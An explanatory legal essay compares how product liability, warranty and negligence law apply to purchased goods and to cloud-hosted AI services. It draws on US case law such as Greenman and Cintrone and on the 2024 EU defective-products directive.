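# Ownership, terms of service and liability for harm: purchased goods and cloud-hosted AI services compared

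## What passes to a buyer of goods that does not pass to a user of hosted AI?

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the injuries and damage their defective products cause. It developed around goods that pass from seller to buyer, such as a kettle that a factory makes, a shop sells and a customer takes home. With a hosted AI system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, the user types into a web page or an app and never receives a copy of the model, which runs on servers that the provider owns or rents. The provider can change the model overnight, and the user's rights come largely from the terms of service, the standard contract that people accept when they open an account.

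What a buyer receives in an ordinary sale determines whether the difference between buying goods and using hosted AI matters when someone gets hurt. The buyer usually receives, together, title, possession, control and the job of maintaining the goods.

### Taking a sale apart

A buyer of goods receives title, which is legal ownership. In the United States, sales of goods fall under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted with local variations. The Vermont General Assembly's *§ 2-106. Definitions* defines a sale as "the passing of title from the seller to the buyer for ...". The parties can choose when title passes. If they don't, the default rule in the New York State Senate's *Passing of Title; Reservation for Security; Limited Application of This Section* is that title passes at shipment if the seller only has to send the goods, and on arrival if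 the seller has to deliver them to their destination.

Possession means holding the thing. A neighbour who borrows a drill possesses it without owning it. Lawyers call this a bailment, and Lumen Learning's *Introduction to Sales and Lease Law* distinguishes it from a sale because possession passes without ownership. A lease is a similar, paid arrangement. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions and Index of Definitions*, the owner (the lessor) gives someone else the right to possess and use goods for a set term, and keeps an interest in whatever is left of them when the term ends.

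Control is the practical power to change, update, monitor or switch off a system. With most manufactured goods, whoever held the thing controlled it, so control hardly needed a separate name. Software updates can leave control with the maker after the sale. A car maker that can send new braking software to a customer's car can change how the car stops, even though it has neither title to the car nor possession of it. The new EU law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), uses the term "manufacturer's control" for this, and the ability to supply updates is enough to meet the definition.

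Maintenance tends to fall to whoever can do it. The owner of a van services it, and may be liable for a crash if the brakes wear out. A hire company services its vans between customers. The user of a hosted AI system cannot patch it, so a fault remains unless the provider fixes it.

Title matters less here than a layperson might expect. Under the same New York section on title, the rights and remedies of buyers and sellers apply "irrespective of title", except where a particular rule refers to it. A seller who delivers a fridge and reserves ownership in the small print has only a security interest, a claim on the fridge to cover an unpaid bill.

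Software developers have had more success at keeping title. In *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that customers of the design-software company Autodesk did not own their copies but were licensees, with permission to use them on stated conditions. The test, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Software Transfers*, is whether the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Vernor had been reselling used copies, and he lost the protection that copyright law gives to people who resell copies they own. The case was about copyright, and its test does not address safety or settle who pays when software injures someone.

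Customers often miss the difference between buying and licensing. Since January 2025, a California law has required sellers of digital goods, including code and applications, to disclose when a buyer gets only a revocable licence (Morrison Foerster, *A New California Digital Content Law Establishes New Requirements for Advertisers*). Plaintiffs' firms have begun to bring proposed class actions under the law, including one against the retailer GameStop (Collins, 2026, *Selling Digital Goods in California*).

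### Five arrangements compared

The table gives the typical position in each arrangement. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numerical parameters, so that others can download it and run it on their own machines.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who possesses it | Who can change it | Who can inspect it | Who keeps the records | Governing contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
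| Bought machine | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, or an engineer the buyer hires | Buyer has the service history; maker has the design and production files | Sale |
| Rented machine | Lessor | Renter, until the term ends | Lessor; renter only as the lease allows | Renter during the term, lessor before and after | Mostly the lessor | Lease |
| Software installed under a licence | Developer, if the licence reserves title to the copy | User holds a copy | Developer, through updates; user, through settings | User can test the copy but rarely sees the source code | User's machine holds the logs; developer has the source code and version history | Licence |
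| Downloaded open-weight model | Depends on the licence; the developer keeps any copyright | Whoever downloads it | Whoever downloads it; the developer cannot reach that copy | Whoever downloads it can test it and examine the weights, though usually not the training data | Whoever runs it has the logs; developer has the training records | Published licence |
| Hosted AI system | Provider, or the companies that supply it | Provider, or the cloud company whose servers it rents | Provider | Provider; the user sees only inputs and outputs | Provider; the user has whatever they saved | Terms of service |

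Some products fit more than one of these rows. A car with remote updates is a purchased good, but its maker can still change it after the sale. A phone app is often a small piece of installed software that connects to a large hosted system.

The developer of an open-weight model may keep the copyright but lose all practical control on the day of release, which is nearly the reverse of what happens with hosted AI. The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that releases an open model as part of its business may well not benefit from the exemption.

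For an injured person, inspection and records probably matter more than title. Someone hurt by a machine they bought can keep it and have an expert examine it, but a person hurt by a hosted system may have only a few screenshots. The company they want to sue holds the logs, the test results and the version of the model that was running that day.

### The people involved

The developer designs and trains the AI model or system. The provider runs a hosted AI system and offers access to it, and is often also the developer. A deployer is a business or public body that uses someone else's AI system to serve its customers or do its work. The user is the person who gives the system its inputs. A third party is an injured person who neither used the system nor agreed to any terms.

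The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that drafts proposals for European legislation, illustrates these roles with several examples in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). In one, a hospital uses a company's medical AI to look for cancer, the system wrongly clears a patient's tissue, and the patient dies after delayed treatment. The hospital is the deployer, the doctor who submits the sample is the user, and the patient is a third party in relation to the AI company. In another, a fleet operator buys self-driving cars and runs them as taxis, and one of them injures a passenger and a bystander, who has no contract with anyone involved.

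It can be hard to tell who is using a hosted system, because it runs on the provider's computers while somebody else types the prompts. The European Law Institute compares driving one's own car with taking a taxi, and proposes four criteria: who chose this software over other means, who decides when to activate it, who supplies the prompts or data, and who first checks the result. A person who asks a chatbot for a good restaurant nearby is the user by all four criteria. If that person instead visits a restaurant-rating site that runs a chatbot in the background, the site's operator is the user. The Institute offers these criteria tentatively, until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the point. It also uses "user" more loosely than the definition above, and would call the hospital the user of the medical AI.

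### Three routes to compensation

Another of the Institute's examples can illustrate all three routes. A woman uploads a photograph of her skin to an AI application that advises people whether to see a doctor. The application tells her not to worry, but she has skin cancer.

*Breach of contract or warranty.* This route rests on a promise. The claimant has to show that the defendant made one and broke it, and that she suffered loss as a result. Whether the defendant was careful is beside the point. A warranty is a promise about quality, and the law reads some warranties into a sale even when the seller never mentions them. California's model jury instructions, known as CACI, list what a claimant must prove. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1231. Implied Warranty of Merchantability* (2025), she must show that:

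- she bought the product from the defendant
- the defendant was in the business of selling such goods
- the product fell short, for instance because it was unfit for its ordinary purpose
- the shortfall was a substantial factor in harming her.

In some cases she must also have told the seller about the problem within a reasonable time. The claim can extend to leased products.

California courts generally allow a warranty claim only if the claimant dealt directly with the defendant, with exceptions for a buyer's family and employees, so a bystander usually cannot recover for breach of warranty. The woman with the skin application accepted the provider's terms and has a contract, but it is doubtful that she bought goods, because she received no title to the hosted system and never possessed it as a renter would. Since July 2025, Vermont's code has recognised a "hybrid transaction", a sale of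 goods bundled with services or a licence, which might describe a robot vacuum cleaner sold with a cloud subscription. A subscription on its own falls outside that definition because it includes no sale of goods. She may be able to rely only on what the provider expressly promised.

In a negligence claim, the claimant alleges that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which usually means the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The judge first decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and in California that duty does not generally cover purely financial loss.

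A negligence claim doesn't require a sale or a contract, and third parties can bring one. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction for products, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), covers carelessness in designing, manufacturing, supplying, inspecting, repairing and renting them. A company that keeps and runs its own system has many opportunities to be careless.

The woman would find it hard to prove her claim, because she would need evidence of what the company tested, what it knew and what a careful company would have done instead. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) argues that some AI systems make proof much harder because they are opaque and unpredictable and may go on learning in use. The paper focuses on technical obstacles that remain even when the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs.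 It quotes an expert group set up by the European Commission, which thought that tracing how an AI system got from input to output could be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive".

Under strict product liability, including the EU's regime, a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Third parties can also claim. In the EU, once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which partly addresses the difficulty of proving a claim when the company holds the records. The EU regime compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm, chiefly death, personal injury and damage to property. Someone who loses money on flawed investment software would need another legal basis for a claim.

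The lack of a handover could be an obstacle to a strict liability claim for a manufacturing defect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires the claimant to prove that the defect was there when the product left the defendant's possession, but a hosted system never leaves the provider's possession. The requirement follows from the traditional reasons for holding manufacturers liable. The parallel instruction for design defects, the Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), does not require this, but the claimant must still prove that the defendant manufactured, distributed or sold a product, and courts still disagree about whether hosted AI is a product or a service.

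Fernández Llorca and colleagues reserve "strict liability" for a broader rule, under which a person who runs something risky for their own purposes must pay whenever the risk materialises, even if there is no defect. That is closer to what lawyers mean by operator liability than to strict *product* liability, which always requires a defect.

### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) sets out the three kinds of defect that American lawyers usually distinguish: a fault in manufacture, a dangerous design, and a failure to warn users of risks. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or from other units on the same production line. Hosted AI has few separate units to compare, so most arguments are likely to be about design and warnings.

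California has two alternative tests for whether a product's design is defective. A design fails the first if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Weighing risks against benefits closely resembles asking whether the designer took reasonable care, and a California appeal court said in 1998 that negligence and strict liability claims merge in design cases. The shift in the burden of proof suggests that this goes a little too far.

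EU law does not use the three categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that legislation requires. The European Law Institute stresses that the test is what the public at large, rather than the particular victim, is entitled to expect, and that it concerns safety, not usefulness. A chatbot is therefore not defective merely because it is dull. An injury does not by itself prove a defect either, because nobody is entitled to absolute safety. The Institute leaves national courts to decide whether the public would expect a skin-cancer application never to miss a cancer, and it expects the threshold to be particularly hard to set while the technology is changing so fast.

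The contract can alter some of these rights. A seller in California can remove implied warranties with words such as "as is" or "with all faults", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1242. Affirmative Defense* (2024). The European Union directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, bars any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. For hosted AI, the remaining questions are whether the missing transfer changes who is liable when the system causes harm, and whether the terms of service can change who is liable.

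## Why does product liability attach when a product leaves its maker?

The usual explanation, known as the change-of-ownership rationale, is that a maker should answer for a product's condition when it passes to the buyer, and the buyer should answer for it afterwards. This suits ordinary goods. A ladder manufacturer can test a ladder before shipping it, but can't control whether the buyer leaves it out in the rain for ten years. Smith (2013) noted in *Proximity-Driven Liability* that lawyers generally assume a seller's control of a product ends with the sale.

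The judges who developed modern product liability used the product's handover mainly to limit liability, and they gave other reasons for imposing it.

### From the contracting buyer to everyone else

For much of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue the supplier only if the two had a contract, a requirement known as privity. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints the decisions that removed this requirement. The leading authority for privity was the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). A contractor had agreed with the postmaster-general to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver, who lost his case because he had no contract with the contractor.

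The contractor in *Winterbottom* had kept responsibility for maintenance, but the driver still lost because the contractor owed that duty only to the postmaster-general. Under the same rule, a patient harmed by a hosted AI system that her hospital subscribes to could not have sued the AI company.

New York's courts made an exception for dangerous articles, first in a case against a seller who had labelled belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) they extended the exception to cars. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and sold the car to a dealer, who resold it to MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care regardless of contract. The duty applies if the product will probably endanger people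 when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the purchaser will use it without testing it again. Cardozo pointed out that the dealer who purchased the car from Buick was almost certain not to use it himself.

MacPherson still had to prove negligence, and he had evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Gladys Escola, a waitress, had less evidence. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in her hand, and another employee threw the pieces away. The California Supreme Court let the jury infer negligence from the accident itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the inference was a roundabout way of imposing liability without negligence, and he wanted the court to impose it openly.

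The court adopted Traynor's view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a combination power tool, which his wife had bought him for Christmas, as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. Writing for the whole court, Traynor held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it places an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. The court thought the details of the sale should not decide the case, and it cited earlier rulings, including *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, that had refused to let manufacturers define their own responsibility.

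Two years later the rule appeared in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. It binds a state's courts only if they adopt it. Section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. But the product must reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

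The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* officially supersedes section 402A. But the European Law Institute reports that most states adopted section 402A, and that the newer Restatement, which leans more towards negligence, has not been widely accepted.

### What the handover does

In these cases, the handover determines who is liable, sets the date as of which a court judges the product, and makes someone else responsible for later use and upkeep. Hosted AI affects each of these differently.

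A manufacturer becomes a possible defendant by putting its product on the market. The injured person need not have received title from the manufacturer. In *MacPherson*, the plaintiff had bought his Buick from a dealer, and Greenman was injured by a tool his wife had bought. A provider that opens a chatbot to the public has also released something for other people to use, and it is no harder to identify than Buick was.

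The date a product leaves its maker matters because other people may damage it afterwards. Traynor's proposal in *Escola* excluded injuries that "cannot be traced to the product as it reached the market". Escola's bottle had stood behind the restaurant counter for at least 36 hours, and she needed evidence that nothing had harmed it there. A hosted system has no delivery date, and its version may change within a day, but no shopkeeper or previous owner can have tampered with it. A court would still have to decide which version to judge, but it would have less need of a date to protect the provider from liability for damage done by others.

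The rationale closest to change of ownership is responsibility for upkeep. Cardozo compared manufacturers with landlords. A landlord who lets a tumbledown house is not normally liable to the tenant's guests, because the tenant has a duty to repair it and the landlord may assume that the tenant will. But a landlord who lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment can be liable, because injury to the public is foreseeable. Cardozo also discussed an older case in which a steam boiler exploded after the buyer had tested and accepted it. The manufacturer was not liable to others, partly because it knew that its own test would not be the last.

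The user of a hosted system has no comparable duty of repair, because they cannot repair it. They do decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, so they can still become responsible for how the system is used, while the provider remains responsible for upkeep. A business that tests a hosted system thoroughly before offering it to customers looks rather more like the buyer of the boiler.

### Do the reasons for strict liability need a transfer?

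Traynor gave several reasons for strict liability in *Escola*, and *Greenman* adopted them by reference. One was that buyers cannot inspect what they buy. Manufacturing processes are often secret, and ordinary people lack the skill to judge them, so they trust the brand. This reason requires only that people use something they cannot check, whether or not title, possession or control is transferred. If anything, possession weakens it, since a buyer can at least have the product examined and the user of a hosted system cannot.

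Another reason was prevention. Traynor wanted responsibility to fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health". This argument assumes that the maker controlled the product before release, and it is no stronger because the maker gives up control afterwards. A provider that can also correct faults after release has more opportunities to prevent injury than a bottler had.

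Users also affect the risk. Beard, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, argue on economic grounds that liability should fall on every party that controls the risk of an accident. They find that strict liability may suit some software, but not software that requires the customer to take an active part in selecting, operating and maintaining it. Customers of hosted AI still select and operate it but don't maintain it, so the argument doesn't clearly settle whether strict liability suits hosted AI.

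Traynor also reasoned that an injury can ruin the injured person, whereas a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers through the price. A company needs paying customers to do this, but it can have them even if it transfers nothing to them. In *Price v. Shell Oil Co* (1970), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease out goods and observed that they could spread the loss through the rent.

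Bystanders pay nothing directly, but an American court, in a decision reproduced by Open Textbooks, reasoned that as a class they indirectly subsidise the liability of manufacturers and sellers, and so help to pay for the insurance.

Subscriptions may even spread the cost of accidents better than sales do. Smith gives the example of American makers of small aircraft, who sold tens of thousands of planes between the 1940s and the 1970s. By the mid-1980s they were selling fewer than a thousand a year, and the price of those planes had to cover claims from all the old ones. A company that charges for continuing access can pay for current accidents out of current fees. But it faces a different insurance problem, because a flawed version of a hosted model reaches every user at once, unlike a flawed bottle that injures one waitress, and so claims may arrive together.

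Finally, Traynor was concerned about proof. A bottler can answer an inference of negligence with evidence of its careful procedures, and an injured person, who knows little about bottling, will struggle to refute that evidence. This reason rests on unequal knowledge. A transfer of possession can reduce that inequality, but hosted AI involves no such transfer.

None of these four reasons requires a transfer of title or control. Together they support strict liability for anyone who commercially releases something that other people will rely on and cannot check. The change-of-ownership rationale explains why a maker's liability should have a limit, but it does not explain well why a careful maker should be liable at all.

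### The European Law Institute's account

The European Law Institute's 2026 paper on software suggests that the main reason for holding makers liable for defects, instead of only for negligence, "seems to be" the detachment between making something available and its use. This detachment gives the maker a chance to remove defects beforehand. A kettle factory can pull a faulty kettle off the line, while a surgeon cannot test an operation before performing it. On this rationale, which does not mention ownership, it makes sense to hold the factory liable for a defective kettle even if it took care, but to hold the surgeon liable only for negligence.

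The Institute acknowledges that this account is harder to apply to software, which may change through updates or continuous learning and may run on servers that the provider still controls. It tentatively proposes asking who uses the software under their own authority, and its four criteria are meant to determine this. Under this test, a chatbot that people prompt themselves counts as a product, even though it runs on the provider's server.

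This answer has the advantage of making the software's location irrelevant. A company shouldn't face a different standard of liability merely because it offers a program through a browser instead of a download. Providers of hosted AI also have a period of detachment, because they can test each version before releasing it. That period shrinks as updates become more frequent, and it may almost disappear in a system that learns continuously from its users.

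The Institute's test does not fully match its rationale, because the rationale concerns the opportunity to check for defects in advance, while the test depends on who is in charge at the moment of use. A social media company can test its content-moderation software before release, just as a chatbot provider can test a chatbot. The Institute still thinks content moderation may be part of a service, because the company itself uses the software. Detachment may be necessary for something to count as a product, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

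### The argument that negligence is enough

Some of the history seems to support a milder rule for hosted AI. The argument is that courts adopted strict liability because the handover separated the maker's conduct from the injury, making carelessness too hard to prove. A provider that keeps control would avoid that separation, so its decisions about testing, monitoring, updating and shutting down would remain open to scrutiny. If these premises are all true, a court can simply ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

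*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) supports the historical premise, describing strict product liability as a response to the difficulty of proving manufacturers' negligence. The conclusion also matches how lawyers usually treat services. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), harm caused by a service normally leads to an inquiry into reasonable care, and software has features of both a product and a service. Smith notes that strict product liability applies only to products, so a manufacturer that switches to a pure service model may no longer be subject to it.

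*Escola* also offers a point in favour of negligence. The waitress was helped by *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an inference of carelessness that requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The bottler no longer had the bottle, so the court had to reason back to when it was filled. A provider still controls its system when the injury happens, so this condition should be easier to meet.

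The rest of the doctrine is less helpful to the claimant. The accident must also be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence. Properly filled bottles don't ordinarily explode, and an expert in *Escola* called the industry's tests "pretty near" infallible. The European Law Institute, by contrast, regards errors in software as a constant and largely unavoidable phenomenon, so a wrong answer from an AI is weak evidence of carelessness. The claimant must also account for her own conduct, which with a chatbot includes everything she typed.

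A more basic weakness is that the provider also controls the evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that even with the records, a negligence claim can fail because an AI system's independent behaviour makes it hard to tell whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends a fault-based approach, but considers it strongest where a court can reconstruct how the person and the AI system planned and acted together. It concedes that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is truly unavailable.

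The historical premise is also incomplete, because difficulty of proof was only one of Traynor's reasons for strict liability. Even if providers handed over perfect records, customers would still be unable to inspect the systems before using them, and providers would still be better placed to prevent injuries and spread the cost.

### The argument that liability should be at least as strict

The opposite argument is that the limits on a maker's liability do not apply to a provider of hosted AI. On this view, the law excused makers from responsibility for later events because they could no longer do much about them and somebody else could, whereas a provider of hosted AI can still act and its users cannot. In Cardozo's comparison, the landlord could rely on a tenant to make the repairs, but a provider of hosted AI cannot rely on its users in that way.

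Smith documents how the excuse has weakened even for purchased goods. The Restatement (Third) warned that a duty to alert customers to every risk discovered after sale could impose "potentially crushing burdens". That concern made sense when manufacturers had no idea who owned their products, but it is less persuasive when a company has each customer's contact details and can update the product remotely. Smith expects sellers' duties to grow as sellers gain more information about their products, access to them and control over them.

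Peck, in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022), argues that a connected product never really leaves its manufacturer's hands, so it makes little sense to treat its design as complete at the point of sale. In 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the south-eastern United States, Tesla remotely unlocked extra battery range in some cars to help their drivers escape. Peck suggests that if Tesla had not done so and a driver had been stranded and hurt, the driver could have argued that the company had a duty to help. The EU has accepted part of this reasoning. Under the 2024 Directive, if a manufacturer retains control of a product after it reaches the market, a court may look at the product's condition when that control ends instead of when it was first sold or supplied.

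However, removing an excuse does not by itself create strict liability. Most of the new duties Smith describes are duties to act reasonably, such as sending a warning or an update when that costs little. Greater control makes it easier to show that a company was careless, but it doesn't follow that a careful company should pay. Peck would judge defects by what consumers reasonably expect, but on causation he would ask what the manufacturer knew or should have known, and what it should have done, which is very close to negligence.

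Another weakness in the argument is that a provider can control the system without controlling the danger. It can alter a model or switch it off, but it does not choose what users ask or whether they follow the advice. Even with full technical access, a provider may be unable to predict which requests will produce a harmful answer.

Another objection is that companies might give up control if keeping it brings more liability, for instance by releasing a system and then declining to update it. Smith, however, thinks that fear of liability could lead companies to seek more control, because they can then monitor products, restrict risky uses and retire old versions. General Motors, for example, leased its first modern electric car to Californians in the late 1990s, which allowed it to take back many of the cars and crush them. It is an open question which effect would dominate for hosted AI.

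The argument for strictness is still the better of the two, at least in its modest form. Traynor's reasons apply at least as well to a provider that keeps control of its product as to a bottler that gave up control, so they justify treating the two alike. Making the provider's liability stricter than the bottler's would need a further reason, such as the unusual danger of the activity.

### How much turns on the choice

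Strict product liability and negligence may differ less in practice than in theory. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that strict product liability has moved towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, where a claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warnings were inadequate. It remains strict for manufacturing defects, but those are the least likely kind of defect in hosted AI.

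Courts can also apply negligence in a way that approaches strict liability. In *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry*, Whitford (1968) used a survey of new-car buyers and interviews with dealers in Wisconsin to study how disputes over defective cars were resolved in practice. He concluded that courts had relaxed the proof of negligence so far that manufacturers already faced "strict liability in fact", and that the type of loss a customer suffered affected the outcome more than the legal theory did.

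Whitford's finding may not carry over to AI. Courts could relax the proof of negligence in car cases because a broken wheel or failed brake suggests that somebody made a mistake. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of a mistake by its provider. Unless courts or legislatures shift the burden of proof to the provider, a negligence rule would probably leave people injured by hosted AI bearing more of their losses than the drivers in Whitford's study did.

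## Did liability ever require a transfer of title?

From the mid-1960s onwards, courts in New Jersey, California, Delaware and several other US states held that strict liability did not require a transfer of title. The question arose because companies that rent out trucks and tools keep title to them. The courts decided that these companies could still be strictly liable for defects such as bad brakes. Title became important again around 2019, in lawsuits over defective goods that merchants had sold through Amazon.

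### Rented trucks

In *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing & Rental Service* (1965), Hertz owned the trucks it leased out and kept much of the control over them. Contract Packers, a delivery business in Jersey City, had nine of the trucks on long-term leases. Its employees drove them and parked them on its premises, but Hertz did the maintenance. Every evening the drivers took the trucks to the Hertz garage for fuel, where they could report faults on a form. A Hertz mechanic inspected the trucks every 14 days, and Hertz gave each one a full service once a year or every 18,000 miles. In a booklet, Hertz promised customers "complete freedom from the responsibilities of truck operation".

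In April 1961 Francisco Cintrone, who worked for Contract Packers, was riding in one of these trucks when it rounded a bend and approached a low railway bridge. The brakes had worked all morning, but when the driver pumped them, the truck kept going. The truck was 11 feet high and the bridge had a clearance of 9 feet 6 inches. The crash injured both men. Cintrone said he had reported faulty brakes on three days of the previous week, though Hertz apparently had no record of this. The trial judge let the jury consider only negligence. The jury asked whether it could dismiss the case if the evidence didn't prove either side negligent, and the judge said yes. About five minutes later, the jury found for Hertz.

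The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Cintrone no longer disputed the finding on negligence, but the court held that the lease carried an implied warranty that the truck was fit for the road. It saw "no good reason" to restrict such warranties to sales. It reasoned that the law implies them because one party is better able to know and control the condition of the goods and to spread the losses they cause. The other party will therefore probably assume that the goods are safe and take fewer precautions. A traveller who rents a car at an airport usually relies on the company completely. The court also quoted a scholar's observation that renters spend less time choosing than buyers and are usually worse judges of quality.

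The warranty lasted for the whole rental. The court made Hertz bear the risk of parts wearing out because a rental company knows the service life of its vehicles and controls the length of the lease. The warranty came from the rental itself, so Hertz would have owed it even if it hadn't agreed to service the trucks. Servicing them gave Hertz a way to meet the warranty, since its "retained supervision and control" allowed it to repair or withdraw a doubtful truck. The warranty's duration may be the most useful part of the decision for hosted AI, because a duty that continues throughout the period of use doesn't depend on a delivery date.

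The court added that Hertz's responsibility could also properly be described as strict liability in tort, but that this did not make Hertz an insurer. Hertz would not be liable, for example, if a driver took a bend too fast and hit a pole, because the vehicle would not have failed. The new jury would have to decide whether the brakes had failed or the driver had misjudged the bridge. It could also find against Cintrone if he had known about the brake problem and unreasonably ridden in the truck anyway.

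The California Supreme Court dealt with title more directly in *Price v. Shell Oil Co* (1970). Shell had leased a fuel truck to the airline Flying Tiger and in 1962 fitted a replacement ladder by an unidentified maker. Both companies helped inspect it. Two years later, the ladder's legs split while a mechanic, Merton Price, was climbing onto an aircraft wing. The trial judge dismissed his negligence and warranty claims, and the jury awarded him $40,000 on strict liability alone.

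Shell argued that a lessor owed only ordinary care. The court unanimously disagreed, holding that keeping title "should make no difference". It could not see how the risk of using a thing could vary with "the legal form under which it is held". It also refused to read the lease's general indemnity clause as passing the loss to Flying Tiger.

Unlike Contract Packers, Flying Tiger had agreed to keep the truck in safe operating condition. Shell was strictly liable anyway, because it had put the truck and its ladder on the market. Control over maintenance therefore strengthens the case against an owner, but California did not require it for liability.

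In *Martin v. Ryder Truck Rental, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court of Delaware extended the rule to a bystander. Ryder had leased a truck to Gagliardi Brothers. Gagliardi had to bring its trucks in for at least eight hours a week, and nobody could repair or adjust them without Ryder's authority. According to the plaintiffs, the brakes failed at a traffic light and the truck struck a stationary car, which hit Dorothy Martin's car and injured her. She and her husband relied on strict liability alone.

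Ryder pointed out that the warranties in the Uniform Commercial Code covered only sales, and argued that the legislature would have mentioned rentals if it had wanted strict liability for them. It cited the Maryland decision *Bona v. Graefe* (1972) to support leaving the matter to legislators. The Delaware court answered that silence in a statute did not stop judges from developing the common law. It thought the policy reasons for strict liability were "especially relevant" where the lessor keeps exclusive control over maintenance and repair.

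The court adopted a Californian argument that bystanders may deserve more protection than users, because users have an opportunity to inspect the product. Users of hosted AI have little such opportunity, so the argument is a weaker reason to protect bystanders more than users. It still supports a claim by someone who never agreed to the terms of service.

### What the Restatement says about supplying without selling

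The American Law Institute took a similar position in section 20 of its Restatement (Third), which the Supreme Court of Texas quoted at length in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. McMillan* (2021). Under that section, a company sells a product when it transfers ownership of it. A company "otherwise distributes" a product when, in a commercial transaction other than a sale, it "provides the product to another either for use or consumption", or as a step towards either. Examples include lessors, bailors and companies that provide products to promote some other commercial activity.

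A company can fall under this rule without charging anything. The Texas court cited its own 1967 decision holding a distributor liable for a free sample of a hair product. In *Delaney v. Towmotor* (1964), which the New Jersey judges relied on in *Cintrone*, a federal appeals court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a forklift it had supplied for a dockside company to try out. The forklift's overhead guard had collapsed and injured a worker. Judge Henry Friendly read the references to sales in earlier cases as "a description of the situation that has most commonly arisen" rather than a deliberate limit. A provider that offers a free chatbot to attract subscribers would probably not escape the rule by arguing that it charged nothing.

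The wording of Section 20 fits hosted AI quite well, since the company provides its system to other people for use. But lessors and bailors hand something over, and the section applies only to products. A court could accept the whole section and still decide that it doesn't cover a chatbot.

### Where the rental rule stops

In *Price*, the court limited strict liability to companies in the business of leasing. Shell argued that there was no evidence it had leased more than one such truck. The court found evidence of other customers and noted that Shell used a printed lease form with blanks for the type of chassis, tank and equipment. A company that offers standard terms to anyone who opens an account would struggle to argue that its transactions are isolated.

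A company can also own a product and lease it out, yet escape strict liability because it only financed the purchase. In *Nath v. National Equipment Leasing Corp* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 1980), Donald Nath had lost three fingers and part of his hand in a wire-stripping machine that he alleged lacked a guard. His employer had chosen the machine and ordered it from the manufacturer before asking the leasing company to finance the purchase. The leasing company had the invoice reissued to show itself as the owner, but never saw the machine.

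The court held that strict liability would do little for safety, because the leasing company neither possessed the machine nor had the expertise to find its defects. Nath could also sue the manufacturer, and had won a $175,000 verdict against it. The leasing company could have spread the cost of accidents by raising its rents, but the court did not think this was enough by itself to justify strict liability. It quoted an earlier Pennsylvania ruling that what matters is "not the means of marketing, but rather the fact of marketing".

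A New York appeal court reached the same result over a garbage truck in 2015, with two judges dissenting, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Leasing Company Which Never Had Possession of the Product*. The court let a negligence claim continue, however, because the lease had appointed the victim's employer to inspect the truck on the leasing company's behalf. These finance cases count against equating ownership with responsibility. On the same reasoning, a bank that owns the chips in a data centre would probably not be strictly liable for a chatbot that runs on them.

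Ausness (1987) examined five kinds of lease and supported strict liability for most lessors, but would require customers to prove negligence for defects that arise after they take the product. This is narrower than the liability in *Cintrone*, where the warranty covered wear during the lease. If the exception exists because the lessor no longer has the goods, it would do little to protect a provider of hosted AI, who still has the system when new faults develop.

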